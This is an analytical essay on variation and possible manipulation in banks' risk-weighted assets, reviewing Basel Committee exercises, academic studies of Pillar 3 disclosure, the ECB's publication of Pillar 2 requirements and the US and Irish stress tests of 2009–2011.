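To show what the differences meant for a whole bank, the Basel Committee assumed that every bank started with a capital ratio of 10%. It replaced each bank's risk weights on governments, banks and companies with the median weights and left everything else unchanged. The most optimistic bank's ratio fell by 2.2 percentage points, to 7.8%. The most conservative bank's rose by 1.8 points, to 11.8%.

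The effect looks modest partly because the three types of borrower made up only about 40% of the average bank's RWA for credit risk. A bank with capital of 10 and RWA of 100, including 40 from these borrowers, has a ratio of 10%. For that ratio to fall to 7.8%, RWA must rise to about 128, so the 40 must become 68. The bank's weights for these borrowers were therefore about 41% below the median. If it was equally optimistic about its mortgages and other loans, the effect on its ratio would be much larger. The Committee calculated that case too but advised caution, since banks have far more data on mortgages than on governments and need to rely less on judgement.

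Twenty-two of the 32 banks stayed within one point of 10%. Of the other ten, two would have lost more than a point and eight would have gained more than that. Measured against the median, unusually cautious banks outnumbered unusually optimistic ones by four to one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that most banks were cheating, although a comparison with the median can't detect optimism that most banks share.

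Committee staff also visited 12 of the banks. Some of the outliers had estimated the risk of very large companies from data on medium-sized ones. Others had adjusted their LGDs by expert judgement because they had too few defaults to work with. The Committee warned that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong, and that finding out would require investigating each case in detail.

The Committee published its charts without the banks' names, so investors could learn that one bank would fall to 7.8% but not which one. This was the most useful comparison anyone had made of banks' models, and it showed that investors were right to worry, but they could not act on it without the names.

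### The case that most of the variation was real

Banks had a good answer to the simpler accusations about their risk weights. The Basel Committee examined confidential returns from just over 100 banks and concluded that up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from differences in what the banks held.

Earlier data partly support this. For 67 of the banks, the Committee could compare average risk weights under Basel II with those under Basel I, the 1988 rules, in which regulators fixed every weight. The averages ranged from 22% to 64% under Basel I and from 11% to 62% under Basel II, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.70. So the averages already differed widely when banks had no say over the weights, and largely the same banks had low averages under both sets of rules.

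The estimate of three quarters has two parts, and the first is firmer. The Committee first gave every bank the industry's average weight for each type of asset, such as corporate loans or mortgages, so that only the mix of assets could make banks differ. About half of the variation remained. That half is hard to dispute, because a bank's mix of assets does not depend on how it models risk. The Committee then tentatively attributed the differences within each type of asset about equally to real risk and to banks' and supervisors' practices. The share attributed to real risk adds roughly another quarter.

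The second part depends on knowing which bank's corporate borrowers are safer, but the data sorted borrowers by the banks' own estimates of their probability of default. A bank whose estimates were too low would therefore appear to have safer borrowers. The Committee acknowledged that nobody knows the true level of risk. Even if two banks reported identical risk-weighted assets, both figures might be wrong.

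Differences in national law explain some of the remaining variation in risk weights. A lender that can seize collateral through the courts within months will lose less on the same default than one in a country where this takes years. Its lower estimate of loss given default (LGD) is correct, and the Basel Committee counted such differences as real differences in risk.

Other differences came from national rules and reflected neither risk nor optimism. Some supervisors still applied a floor based on the Basel I requirements, which raised RWA at the 16 affected banks by between almost nothing and nearly 80%. Countries also differed in their accounting standards, how they treated defaulted loans, and how much of a portfolio they let a bank leave on the standardised approach.

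Comparisons between US and European banks were especially misleading. US banks generally reported higher average risk weights, which some investors took as a sign that European banks were too optimistic about their risks. Butt reports Samuels's view that the comparison was useless. US banks had concentrated on managing the unweighted size of their balance sheets, which gave them a reason to hold riskier loans with higher returns. A US bank that did so would have a higher average weight than a European one even if both used the same model.

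According to *More Transparency Needed in Risk-Weighted Assets*, an opinion piece in American Banker, many commentators doubted that manipulation played so small a part, and some thought the Committee's proposals were too timid. The Committee had measured how much the banks' estimates differed, but it had not checked whether the low estimates came from the banks that stood to gain most from them, so it had not really tested for manipulation.

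### Three studies that looked for a motive

Mariathasan and Merrouche, in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), used published accounts from 115 banks in 21 developed countries to compare each bank's average risk weight before and after its supervisor approved its internal models. The average fell after approval, and it fell most at banks with little capital. The effect was also stronger in countries where the legal framework for supervision was weak, or where one supervisor had many banks using internal models to oversee.

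A fall in risk weights after a bank's models were approved is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. Basel II was meant to reward banks that adopted models with somewhat lower capital requirements, and banks with safe borrowers had the most reason to apply. The larger fall at weakly capitalised banks is harder to explain without manipulation, because there is no obvious reason why better measurement should mainly help banks that were short of capital. The paper concluded that at least some banks had manipulated their weights.

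An outsider could therefore have found evidence in published data that banks' risk estimates were optimistic. But the evidence concerned 115 banks as a group, so a bondholder couldn't use it to tell whether a particular weakly capitalised bank had understated its risks or had sold its riskiest loans, as one would also expect such a bank to do.

Plosser and Santos, both at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, removed that ambiguity in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014) by looking at syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower under the same contract. If two members of a syndicate report different PDs, the borrower can't be the reason. They used confidential data that US banks report to their supervisors.

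Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrowers. The pattern held after accounting for each bank's usual level of optimism, so it wasn't just that some banks always gave low estimates. Across a portfolio, the difference in the estimated probability of default could be as large as one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%. The bias was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where banks had more to gain and there was less chance of anyone noticing.

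This is strong evidence, partly because a low estimate of the probability of default raises a bank's reported capital ratio. If banks differed only through honest error, those with optimistic estimates should look better capitalised than the rest, but Plosser and Santos found that they looked worse capitalised. They also found that the low-capital banks' estimates explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests that the estimates contained less information as well as being too low.

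*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compared banks' risk estimates with what happened to the loans. German banks had moved to internal models one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans under its own model and others still under the standardised approach. The loan-level records came from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and are also confidential.

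The PDs that banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. If the bank in the 100 million loan example reported a PD of 1% when the true PD was between 1.5% and 2%, the formula would understate its RWA by between an eighth and a fifth. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default and loss rates than other loans, even though they carried lower risk weights.

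The severe recession after 2007 may explain part of the shortfall, because a long-run PD is expected to be too low in a bad year. It does much less to explain why loans under the models did worse than loans under the standardised approach in the same economy, and it doesn't explain the interest rates at all. Banks charged more for the loans they had made under the models, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew the risk was higher than the figure reported to the regulator.

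Investors could not make that comparison because Pillar 3 reports gave only averages for whole grades of borrowers. The two studies that came closest to showing that banks manipulated their risk weights both needed loan-level data that only supervisors held.

### What regulators did about it

The ECB inspected banks' internal models in a targeted review that ran from 2016 to 2021 and involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors found more than 5,000 deficiencies. The resulting corrections and restrictions raised risk-weighted assets by about 275 billion euros, or 12% of the total for the models under review.

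The increase supports the investors' suspicion that the figures had been too low on average. It does not measure deliberate optimism, because a supervisor may add a margin to a model when its data are poor, without knowing whether its estimates are too high or too low. The ECB also let banks keep using their models. It published the overall results but dealt with each bank privately, so investors could see the improvement in a bank's RWA figures only as an increase attributed to regulation or model changes.

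In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a blunter measure, the output floor, which stops a bank's total RWA from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach. Suppose the 100 million loan, with its standardised weight of 100%, were a bank's only asset. At a PD of 1%, the bank's modelled RWA are 92.32 million and the floor has no effect. If the bank cuts the PD to 0.5%, its modelled RWA fall to 69.61 million, but it must report 72.5 million, and cutting the PD further does not lower that figure.

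The floor limits how much a bank can gain from underestimating risk, without anyone having to prove that it did so. It also penalises a bank whose borrowers are as safe as its models estimate. Because the floor applies to total risk-weighted assets, a bank can still understate the risk of one portfolio if its other weights are high enough. The European Union is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to the full 72.5% in 2030.

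The same agreement removed some of the discretion that had caused the disagreements. Banks can no longer use their own LGD estimates for other banks or for companies with annual revenue above 500 million euros, and no corporate PD may be below 0.05%. Large companies and banks were two of the three groups in the 2013 exercise. The third group, governments, had by far the widest spread, but its treatment stayed the same because the Committee couldn't agree on a new one.

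US regulators went further and proposed in 2023 to stop using internal credit models in capital requirements, partly because the models produced differences between banks that risk didn't justify. The industry fought the proposal because of its overall cost, and in 2026 the regulators replaced it with a version that would require much less capital but still drop the credit models. For the largest American banks, this would come close to what 83% of the investors in the Barclays survey wanted in 2012.

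## Whether investors react when Pillar 3 reports appear

Supervisors' private data showed that some banks had understated their risks, and Pillar 3 reports weren't detailed enough to prove it. The reports might still contain information worth trading on. Researchers usually test this with an event study, which estimates the return a share would have earned without the disclosure and subtracts it from the actual return. They attribute the difference, called the abnormal return, to the disclosure. *Investor Reaction to Financial Disclosures Across Topics* (2018) applied this method to the notices that US companies file after important events.

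Suppose a bank's shares fall by 1.5% on the day it publishes its Pillar 3 report. The whole market falls by 1% that day, and this bank's shares normally move by 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. They would probably have fallen by 1.2% anyway, so the abnormal return is −0.3%.

That figure alone is not evidence that investors reacted to a report, because bank shares move for many reasons. If the daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5%, researchers need nearly 100 reports before an average move of 0.3% can be distinguished from chance. They need more if several banks publish in the same week, because much of the same news affects those banks' shares.

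If half the reports please investors and half disappoint them, the average abnormal return will be close to zero even if every report moved a price, so researchers have to sort the reports by what they contain. They also have to choose how many days to count. A ten-day window gives investors time to read a long report, but it includes so much other news that detecting the same 0.3% would take nearly 1,000 reports.

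### Australia and Europe

Most European banks published a Pillar 3 report once a year, after their annual report. Australian banks published similar information every quarter, separately from their annual reports. Researchers who studied both found no share price reaction to the European reports. In Australia, investors reacted positively when a report showed an increase in capital and negatively when it showed a decline in credit quality.

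The Australian investors ignored changes in risk-weighted assets (RWA) but paid attention to total credit exposure, which doesn't depend on a bank's model. This is odd, given that analysts often ask about RWA on earnings calls, as *The open data revolution in banking falls short* noted. One explanation is that RWA can fall either because borrowers have become safer or because the bank has adopted a model that assigns them less risk. An investor who can't tell which may reasonably do nothing. Investors may also have stopped believing the figures, as many told Barclays in 2012.

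Either way, the result is discouraging for Pillar 3, which was supposed to make investors penalise banks that used optimistic models. A bank that lowered its estimates of default probability would have needed less capital, and the resulting fall in RWA would not have reduced its share price.

The contrast between the two regions suggests that timing matters, but it can't isolate timing, because Australian reports were also more frequent and the two banking systems differ in many other ways. The Australian reports were also only partly separate from financial statements. Listed banks published most of their Pillar 3 tables twice a year, at the same time as those statements, and only some tables every quarter. The four largest banks' year-end reports were 66 to 104 pages long in 2014. The shorter reports published between financial results were probably the most likely to contain new information.

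Even a delay of a few hours can matter. Commonwealth Bank, one of the four, once published its Pillar 3 report about three hours after its results, according to Banking Day's *Pillar 3 disclosure delayed*. By then, the conference call with investors had only about 20 minutes left, so analysts had almost no chance to read the report and ask about it.

Banking Day's *Pillar 3 reports needed sooner* reports that Australia's regulator later wanted more detail on capital each quarter, in time for release with the normal financial statements. This should help analysts, but when a bank publishes its profits and risk figures on the same morning, researchers can't use an event study to tell which of them moved the price.

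### Bondholders of the largest banks

Shareholders can profit from an optimistic model, so they are not the investors Pillar 3 most needs to reach. *Mandatory disclosures*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield (Dasgupta, 2021), looked instead at bondholders of systemically important banks, those whose failure would threaten the wider financial system.

Bonds are harder to study than shares because many trade rarely and some have far more volatile prices than others. Dasgupta put the bonds' returns on a common scale, subtracted a benchmark return and tested the remainder over four periods around publication, but detected no effect from the Pillar 3 reports.

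The loan example suggests how large an effect to look for. If all the bank's lenders had recognised that its PD was optimistic, charging an extra 0.15 percentage points of interest would have cancelled its gain. When the yield on a five-year bond rises by that much, the price falls by roughly 0.7%. A fall of that size should be detectable if it happened at many banks, but if only a few were optimistic, the average fall could easily be too small to detect. Dasgupta's result is therefore evidence against Pillar 3 reports routinely moving bond prices, but it doesn't show that bondholders would ignore an alarming one.

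### Why prices might not move

The simplest explanation for the lack of reaction is that investors already had most of the information. d'Arcy, Dong and colleagues point out in *Is Risk Disclosure in Banks' Pillar 3 Reporting Informative?* that Pillar 3 overlaps heavily with IFRS 7, the accounting standard on disclosures about financial instruments. Both require value-at-risk figures and analyses of credit exposures, for example. A European investor who had read the annual report would have found much of the Pillar 3 report familiar. If so, the lack of reaction is weak evidence about whether the information was useful, because the price would have moved weeks earlier, when the annual report came out.

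This can't fully explain the lack of reaction, because much of what Pillar 3 adds to the accounts concerns banks' models, and investors didn't react to that either. Perhaps they couldn't make sense of it. Dasgupta cites HSBC's 105-page Pillar 3 report for 2020, published on top of a 382-page annual report, as an example of how voluminous bank disclosure has become.

The reports may also have hardly any readers. Pilková, Munk and colleagues (2021), in *Pillar 3*, examined the web server logs of two large Slovak banks. At the first bank, the quarterly Pillar 3 page featured in 37% of analysed visits in the first quarter of 2009, during the crisis, and 24% in the first quarter of 2015. The half-yearly reports page's share of visits fell from 17% to less than 1%. Visitors were more interested in the page about the group that owned the bank.

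Web traffic is a poor measure of market discipline, because one fund manager with 500 million to invest matters more than a thousand students. Big international groups also own most banks in that part of Europe, so a serious creditor might well go straight to the parent's report. But if many investors had been using the reports to monitor the first bank, the half-yearly page would probably not have lost nearly all its share of visits.

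A third explanation is that creditors understand the reports but don't care, because they expect a government to rescue the bank. Suppose a report leads bondholders to think that a bank has a 0.4% chance of failing each year rather than 0.2%, and that they would lose 60% of their money if it did. They should want an extra 0.12 of a percentage point in interest, and the price of a five-year bond should fall by about 0.5%. If they expect a rescue in four cases out of five, they should want only a fifth as much extra interest, and the price should fall by about 0.1%, which few event studies could detect.

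There is older evidence that creditors behave like this. *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (2025) cites a 1996 study of US banks by Flannery and Sorescu, which found that interest rates on bank bonds became less sensitive to each bank's risks when government policy made investors more confident that the government would protect them. Dasgupta's sample was the banks that governments would find hardest to let fail, so an expected rescue could explain the whole result.

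An expected rescue does much less to explain why European share prices didn't react. Rescues usually protect creditors better than shareholders, who often lose most of their money even when the bank survives. European shareholders therefore had good reason to care about the reports, so stale news seems the likelier explanation. Either explanation fits the bond prices equally well. Researchers could test them by comparing bonds that a government would probably protect with bonds from the same bank that it would probably allow to take losses. If only the second group moved when a report came out, the report must have contained new information.

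In *Information Content and Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2023), Dasgupta suggests that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse that year support these doubts about market discipline.

### Effects that don't show up on the day

An event study measures only how investors react around publication, so it might miss the benefit if Pillar 3 reports gradually gave outsiders a better understanding of banks.

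According to *Information effects of the Basel bank capital and risk pillar 3 disclosures*, analysts' forecasts for Australian banks became more accurate after Pillar 3 reporting began, while the market reacted less to those forecasts. Analysts seem to have gained information that only banks and regulators had held before, but everyone else gained it too, so the forecasts contained less new information. This is some of the better evidence that anyone uses the reports, but it is a before-and-after comparison in one country, and Pillar 3 arrived during the financial crisis. Banks' profits became easier to forecast once the worst of the crisis was over, regardless of what the banks disclosed.

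Another indicator is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. *The Impact of Pillar 3 Disclosures on Asymmetric Information and Liquidity* (Parwada, Lau and Ruenzi, 2015) studied the 54 largest banks in six countries and found that spreads narrowed after Pillar 3 reporting began in Australia, Canada, India and the UK, but not in South Africa or Singapore.

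Spreads narrowed in four of the six countries, which counts against some theorists' argument that publishing regulatory information makes bank shares harder to trade. They reason that equally uninformed investors can trade without fearing that the other side knows more. But spreads didn't narrow in the other two countries, so the pattern could partly reflect how each country's market recovered from the crisis.

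Giner, Allini and Zampella (2020), in *The Value Relevance of Risk Disclosure*, asked whether banks that disclose more are worth more. They took banks listed in London, Paris, Frankfurt, Madrid and Milan from 2007 to 2014, read their disclosures and scored how much of the required risk information each one gave. The requirements came from IFRS 7 and are nearly identical to those of Pillar 3. The researchers then added the score to a standard equation for a company's market value, which in outline is:

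Market value = a + b × book value + c × earnings + d × disclosure score

A positive d means that, between two banks with the same book value and earnings, investors pay more for the one that discloses more. Giner and colleagues found a positive association for several kinds of risk disclosure. They also found that the risk measures in the main financial statements were related to market value only when the equation included the disclosure score. This suggests that investors need the explanation to use the figures.

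But the score measures how much a bank discloses, not whether the news is good. A well-run bank probably has better reporting systems and would be worth more even if nobody read its reports. So although the study covers more countries, it is much weaker evidence than the Australian price moves that disclosure affects prices.

Earlier research was contradictory. Giner and colleagues cite Woods and Marginson, who found UK banks' derivatives disclosures incomplete, hard to compare and too generic to be useful. They also cite Baumann and Nier, who found that banks with fuller risk disclosures had less volatile share prices, in a sample from 31 markets.

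### What the wording gives away

Besides tables, a Pillar 3 report contains a good deal of prose, which the bank can phrase more or less as it likes. d'Arcy and colleagues collected 696 Pillar 3 reports and the matching annual reports from European banks for 2008 to 2021. They used a dictionary built for banking to measure whether each report had become more optimistic or pessimistic since the previous year. After cleaning the data, they had 462 pairs of reports.

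When a bank's Pillar 3 report became more optimistic, its capital position tended to have improved, and the link was stronger if its annual report had also become more positive. A shift toward pessimism in the Pillar 3 report was not a reliable guide to the bank's capital position. D'Arcy and colleagues also found signs of obfuscation in the years before the 2015 revision of Pillar 3. Some banks' annual reports became more positive as their Pillar 3 reports became less so, which made the Pillar 3 reports less informative. This effect weakened after 2015, when the Basel Committee introduced its standard templates.

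This finding supports templates, because a bank has less room to obscure a number with wording when it must publish that number in a fixed row. But the study doesn't show that investors noticed the wording, since it compares the wording with the bank's capital, not with its share or bond prices. Investors had little need to notice it, because the same report includes the capital ratio.

### A model in which disclosure makes banks safer

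Economic theory gives a clearer reason to expect disclosure to have an effect. In one model, banks compete for deposits, and better risk management costs money but makes a bank more likely to survive. Depositors accept a lower interest rate from a safer bank if disclosure lets them see how well it manages risk. Without that information, a bank that improves its risk management pays the full cost and still has to offer the same rate. Stricter disclosure rules therefore make banks safer in the model, and they also increase the benefit of raising capital requirements.

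For example, suppose a bank owes its lenders 100 million and has a 2% chance of failing this year, in which case they would lose half their money. Spending 0.3 million on better risk management would cut that chance to 1%. The bank's shareholders would lose a stake worth 10 million if it failed, so the improvement is worth 0.1 million to them directly. The rest of the benefit goes to the lenders, and the bank shares in it only if they charge less interest.

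| | Interest saved | Direct benefit to shareholders | Total benefit | Worth spending 0.3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders can't see the improvement | 0 | 0.1 million | 0.1 million | No |
| Lenders see it, and all expect to bear losses | 0.5 million | 0.1 million | 0.6 million | Yes |
| Lenders see it, and half expect to bear losses | 0.25 million | 0.1 million | 0.35 million | Yes |
| Lenders see it, and a fifth expect to bear losses | 0.1 million | 0.1 million | 0.2 million | No |

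The difference between the first and second rows is disclosure. In the last row, the bank publishes just as much and the lenders understand it just as well, but most of them are insured or expect a rescue, so the bank doesn't bother.

The model is probably right about what follows if lenders can see a bank's quality and have a reason to care, but bond prices give no sign that those conditions hold at the largest banks. The model also assumes that the published information is at least roughly true. A bank that can look safer by lowering its PDs, at almost no cost, has less reason to spend 0.3 million on being safer.

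Shareholders should welcome disclosure in the second and third rows, because their total benefit exceeds the 0.3 million the bank spends. The shares of 145 listed European banks reacted negatively to 15 announcements between 2011 and 2013 about the EU law that brought in the Basel III reforms, including wider disclosure. This is a weak test of the model, because the same law also raised capital requirements, which shareholders had reason to dislike.

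### Whether banks behaved differently

Even the Australian results show only that investors were paying attention, because a price move is not evidence that investors influenced what a bank did. None of the studies of Pillar 3 reports found that a bank had changed its model or taken less risk because of what it had to publish.

The closest result concerns IFRS 7. Lobo and colleagues (2024), as cited by d'Arcy and colleagues, found that banks took significantly less risk after adopting the standard, especially where authorities enforced accounting rules more strictly. Because IFRS 7 and Pillar 3 require very similar information, this is a good reason to think that risk disclosure can change what banks do.

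There are two problems with applying the IFRS 7 finding to Pillar 3. First, companies had to follow IFRS 7 from financial years starting in 2007, just before a crisis that made nearly every bank more cautious, so the crisis may explain the change. The effect was stronger in countries with strict enforcement, which suggests that disclosure played a part, unless supervisors in those countries also pushed banks harder during the crisis. Second, IFRS 7 disclosures appear in the audited notes to a bank's accounts, while Pillar 3 reports need no outside audit. If banks behaved more carefully because an auditor was checking the figures, Pillar 3 wouldn't have had the same effect.

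Bischof and colleagues (2022) found that banks published substantially more about their risks when Pillar 3 took effect, even though IFRS 7 already required much of the same information. The increase was larger where the central bank supervised banks and where supervisors had more resources. Banks under more pressure from markets also complied better, so investors may have had some effect on what banks published. But the two sets of rules differed mainly in who enforced them, and banks seem to have taken disclosure more seriously when the authority that set their capital requirements also required it.

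Even if Pillar 3 affected risk-taking, the effect would be hard to detect. Basel II introduced the disclosure rules together with the internal models that they describe, so the banks that began publishing PDs had also just begun using them to set their capital. Either change could have caused a later shift in their lending. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could measure the effect of internal models because German banks adopted them one portfolio at a time. A comparable test of Pillar 3 would need similar banks that came under the disclosure rules at different times while their capital rules stayed the same.

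## When the supervisor's judgement is published instead

Investors have good reason to discount a bank's estimate of its own risk, because the bank gains from a low one. A supervisor has no such direct stake and can inspect the loan files. In January 2020 the ECB began publishing a figure that sums up its view of each large euro-area bank. European share prices had barely moved when banks published their own Pillar 3 reports, but investors might take more notice of a figure the bank didn't produce.

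### The Pillar 2 requirement

The figure is the Pillar 2 requirement (P2R), the extra capital a supervisor sets for one bank after reviewing it. It comes on top of the 8% minimum and covers risks that the Pillar 1 formulas miss or underestimate, such as a weak business model, poor governance or unstable funding. It is binding, and a bank that falls short may face sanctions.

Suppose the bank with the 100 million loan has a P2R of 2%. At a PD of 1%, its risk-weighted assets are 92.32 million, so it needs 9.23 million of capital, compared with 7.39 million without the P2R. If it halves the PD, the requirement falls to 6.96 million, because the P2R is also a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A supervisor who thought the new PD was too low could raise the P2R, but would have to raise it to about 5.3% to restore the original requirement, and the average in the study below was 2.1%.

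The P2R reflects confidential data and on-site inspections that investors don't have access to. But it is a single percentage, and readers can't recompute it or test it against later defaults. They have to trust the supervisor, much as readers of some assessments of AI developers have to trust METR, a research non-profit that sees evidence they can't see.

### What happened to funding costs

Before 2020, outsiders could see only some banks' P2Rs. EU market abuse law treats the figure as inside information, so listed banks had to publish it, and some other banks chose to. These two groups made up 69% of the 120 banks that the ECB supervised directly. All the largest global banks published, but only about a quarter of custodian banks, which look after securities for clients, did. The ECB released nearly all the missing figures in January 2020, and EU law made publication compulsory from June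 2021.

In *Bank transparency and market efficiency* (2025), Beyer and Dautović, both economists at the ECB, used this uneven start to compare "transparent" banks, which published their P2R, with "opaque" ones. They measured each bank's cost of funding as its annual interest expense divided by its total liabilities. Their main equation is, in outline:

Cost of funding = a × P2R + b × T + c × T × P2R + bank effect + country effect + controls

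T is 1 if the bank publishes its P2R and 0 if it doesn't. The bank effect removes permanent differences between banks, and the country effect removes anything that affected all banks in a country in a given quarter. The controls include size, deposits, bad loans and capital ratios. The coefficient a measures the link between P2R and funding cost at banks that don't publish, and a + c measures it at those that do.

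In a simpler version without the P2R, transparent banks paid 0.15 percentage points less than opaque banks, which paid 1.31% on average. Beyer and Dautović report this 11.5% saving as their main result.

In the full equation, each extra point of P2R at opaque banks went with a funding cost 0.20 percentage points lower, an odd result, since lenders seemed to reward the banks that worried the supervisor most. At transparent banks the link was slightly positive, at 0.03. Publishing therefore lowered funding costs for safe banks and raised them for risky ones. The table uses the published coefficients to show the change in funding cost, in percentage points, at different levels of P2R.

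| P2R | Main equation | Allowing each bank its own trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| 2.1% (average) | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 3% | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| 4% | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The second column is a check on the first. If transparent banks' costs were already falling faster for some other reason, the main equation would overstate the effect of disclosure. Giving each bank its own trend cut the saving at the average bank to 0.08 of a point, or 6.1%. Beyer and Dautović recommend including the trends, so 6.1% is a better summary of their evidence than 11.5%.

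The 31.1% saving they report for the safest quarter of banks, those with a P2R below 1.5%, is probably a slip, because the coefficients don't support it. At a P2R of 1.5%, the equation with trends implies a saving of 0.18 points, or 13%, and a bank would need a P2R of almost zero to save 31%. The same coefficients do reproduce the 6.1% saving for the average bank.

### How far to trust the comparison

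Beyer and Dautović found little sign that good banks were more likely to choose to publish. The distributions of P2R in the two groups overlapped almost perfectly, and a formal test showed no significant difference between them (p = 0.43). Listed banks had no choice about publishing anyway. Transparent banks were larger and relied less on deposits, but those differences disappeared once Beyer and Dautović controlled for each bank's permanent characteristics.

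These tests don't deal with timing. Because the bank effect absorbs everything constant, the estimated saving depends on banks that changed from opaque to transparent during the study, and a bank may start publishing just when it has good news or is preparing to sell bonds. The ECB's release in January 2020 would have been a cleaner test, since it exposed banks that hadn't volunteered. But Beyer and Dautović write that they stopped in the first quarter of 2020 to keep out the pandemic, which leaves at most one quarter after the release. (The notes to their regression tables give the end of 2020 instead.)

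Funding cost is also a blunt measure because it covers all of a bank's liabilities, including insured deposits, and changes slowly. When the researchers added the previous quarter's funding cost to the equation, the effect at the average bank was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The negative slope at opaque banks is hard to explain too. If lenders didn't know the P2R, their rates should have been unrelated to it, and they had no obvious reason to charge riskier banks less. Something else probably affected those banks' costs, and it may also have affected the comparison with transparent banks.

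Even taken at face value, the study finds that lenders hardly penalised risk. They charged a transparent bank about 0.03 of a point more for each extra point of P2R, and the estimate fell slightly below zero once the equation included trends. In the loan example, all the bank's lenders had to charge an extra 0.15 to make an optimistic PD unprofitable. The study also doesn't test whether any bank took less risk because its P2R was public, so it measures only monitoring.

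### The American test of 2009

Stress tests reveal much more of a supervisor's judgement than a Pillar 2 requirement does. In a stress test, the supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe hypothetical recession. In spring 2009, US regulators did this for the country's 19 largest banks. On 24 April they published the method and gave the banks their results in private. They planned to publish results on 4 May but had not yet decided how much to reveal.

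Hennessey (2009), a former director of the White House's National Economic Council, weighed the choice that same day in *Should bank stress test results be public*. He worried that a bank healthy enough to survive might suffer just from appearing near the bottom of the list, but he still favoured publication because he thought a run was unlikely and better-informed markets were much more likely. In May the regulators published results for each bank and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total, and no run followed.

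According to *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013), the success may have had less to do with the numbers than with what the regulators had committed to in advance. They had explained what a bank needed to pass, what it would have to do if it failed, and what they would do about it. Anyone could then check whether the regulators kept to this, which made it harder for them to go easy on a weak bank.

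### Two verdicts on the Irish banks

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published the results of a test of 91 banks on 23 July 2010. Seven fell below the pass mark, a capital ratio of 6%, and their combined shortfall was 3.5 billion euros. Analysts had expected about that many failures but a shortfall of up to 90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*.

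Both of Ireland's largest banks passed. Interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, listed Allied Irish Banks (AIB) as falling from 7.0% to 6.5% under stress and Bank of Ireland from 9.2% to 7.1%. The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* reported that AIB cleared the mark by 352 million euros and that its shares rose by as much as 5.4%. But RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* noted that AIB's pass assumed it would complete a plan to raise 7.4 billion euros by the end of the year, more than 20 times the margin by which it passed.

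Four months later Ireland agreed an 85 billion euro rescue with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The conditions included new stress tests of its banks, according to European Sources Online (2011).

CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) shows how the test could miss so much. In the adverse scenario, the EU economy stagnated in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011, which was much milder than the actual 4.2% fall in 2009. Banks marked down government bonds only if they held them for trading. Supervisors challenged the results, but the largest cross-border banks had calculated theirs with their own internal models, so the results were only partly the supervisors' judgement. The test also didn't cover liquidity, which the Irish banks lost when corporate depositors and wholesale lenders withdrew money that the banks couldn't replace.

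CEBS published each bank's test result and holdings of European government debt. A sceptical analyst could therefore assume larger losses on the bonds and redo part of the test, but couldn't do the same for AIB's property loans.

The Central Bank of Ireland ran the next test very differently. It hired BlackRock Solutions, a specialist in loan losses, to estimate what four banks would lose, and the Boston Consulting Group to challenge BlackRock's work. French and Italian regulators reviewed the test. BlackRock didn't see the banks' loss estimates, so they couldn't influence its own. Its staff read individual loan files, and valuers drove past mortgaged houses to check that the recorded values were plausible. In the adverse scenario, Irish house prices fell by a third over two years. BlackRock also assumed that Irish lenders would repossess homes as often as British lenders did, because Ireland's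 low repossession rate might not last.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) puts the results next to the banks' own forecasts. The table gives losses for the four banks in the adverse scenario, in billions of euros.

| | Banks' own forecast to 2013 | Central Bank's estimate to 2013 | BlackRock's estimate over the life of the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 6.3 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
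| Loans to companies | 7.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Commercial property | 5.8 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Consumer and other loans | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Total | 22.2 | 27.7 | 40.1 |

The Central Bank's estimates, derived from BlackRock's, were 25% above the banks' forecasts overall and about 50% above them for mortgages and commercial property. The banks were more pessimistic than the Central Bank about loans to companies, so they hadn't simply lowered every forecast. Pillar 3 has no such comparison to show readers where an outsider with full access to the loans disagreed with the bank, and by how much.

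A reader could also follow the calculation from losses to capital. The four banks had 13.3 billion euros of starting capital, 9.9 billion of existing provisions, 3.9 billion of expected operating profit and 3.5 billion of capital raised since the end of 2010. Subtracting 27.7 billion of loan losses and 13.2 billion of losses on assets they had to sell leaves them 10.3 billion below zero. They needed another 8.4 billion to reach the 6% minimum, a gap of 18.7 billion, and the Central Bank added a buffer of 5.3 billion, for a total of 24 billion.

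AIB's share of that was 13.3 billion, eight months after it had passed the first test with 352 million to spare. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Ireland's economy had deteriorated in between, and the second test covered three years instead of two and included the asset sales. But differences in method can hardly account for the whole gap.

### Why one result was easier to believe

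The Irish test was easier to believe because it was severe, but any supervisor can pick a frightening scenario. It probably mattered more that someone with no reason to flatter the banks had examined the loans, and that the report was detailed enough for readers to find the assumption they disagreed with. The rescue agreement had also set aside 35 billion euros for the banks, so the Central Bank could announce a 24 billion euro shortfall together with the money to cover it. The US Treasury had likewise promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately.

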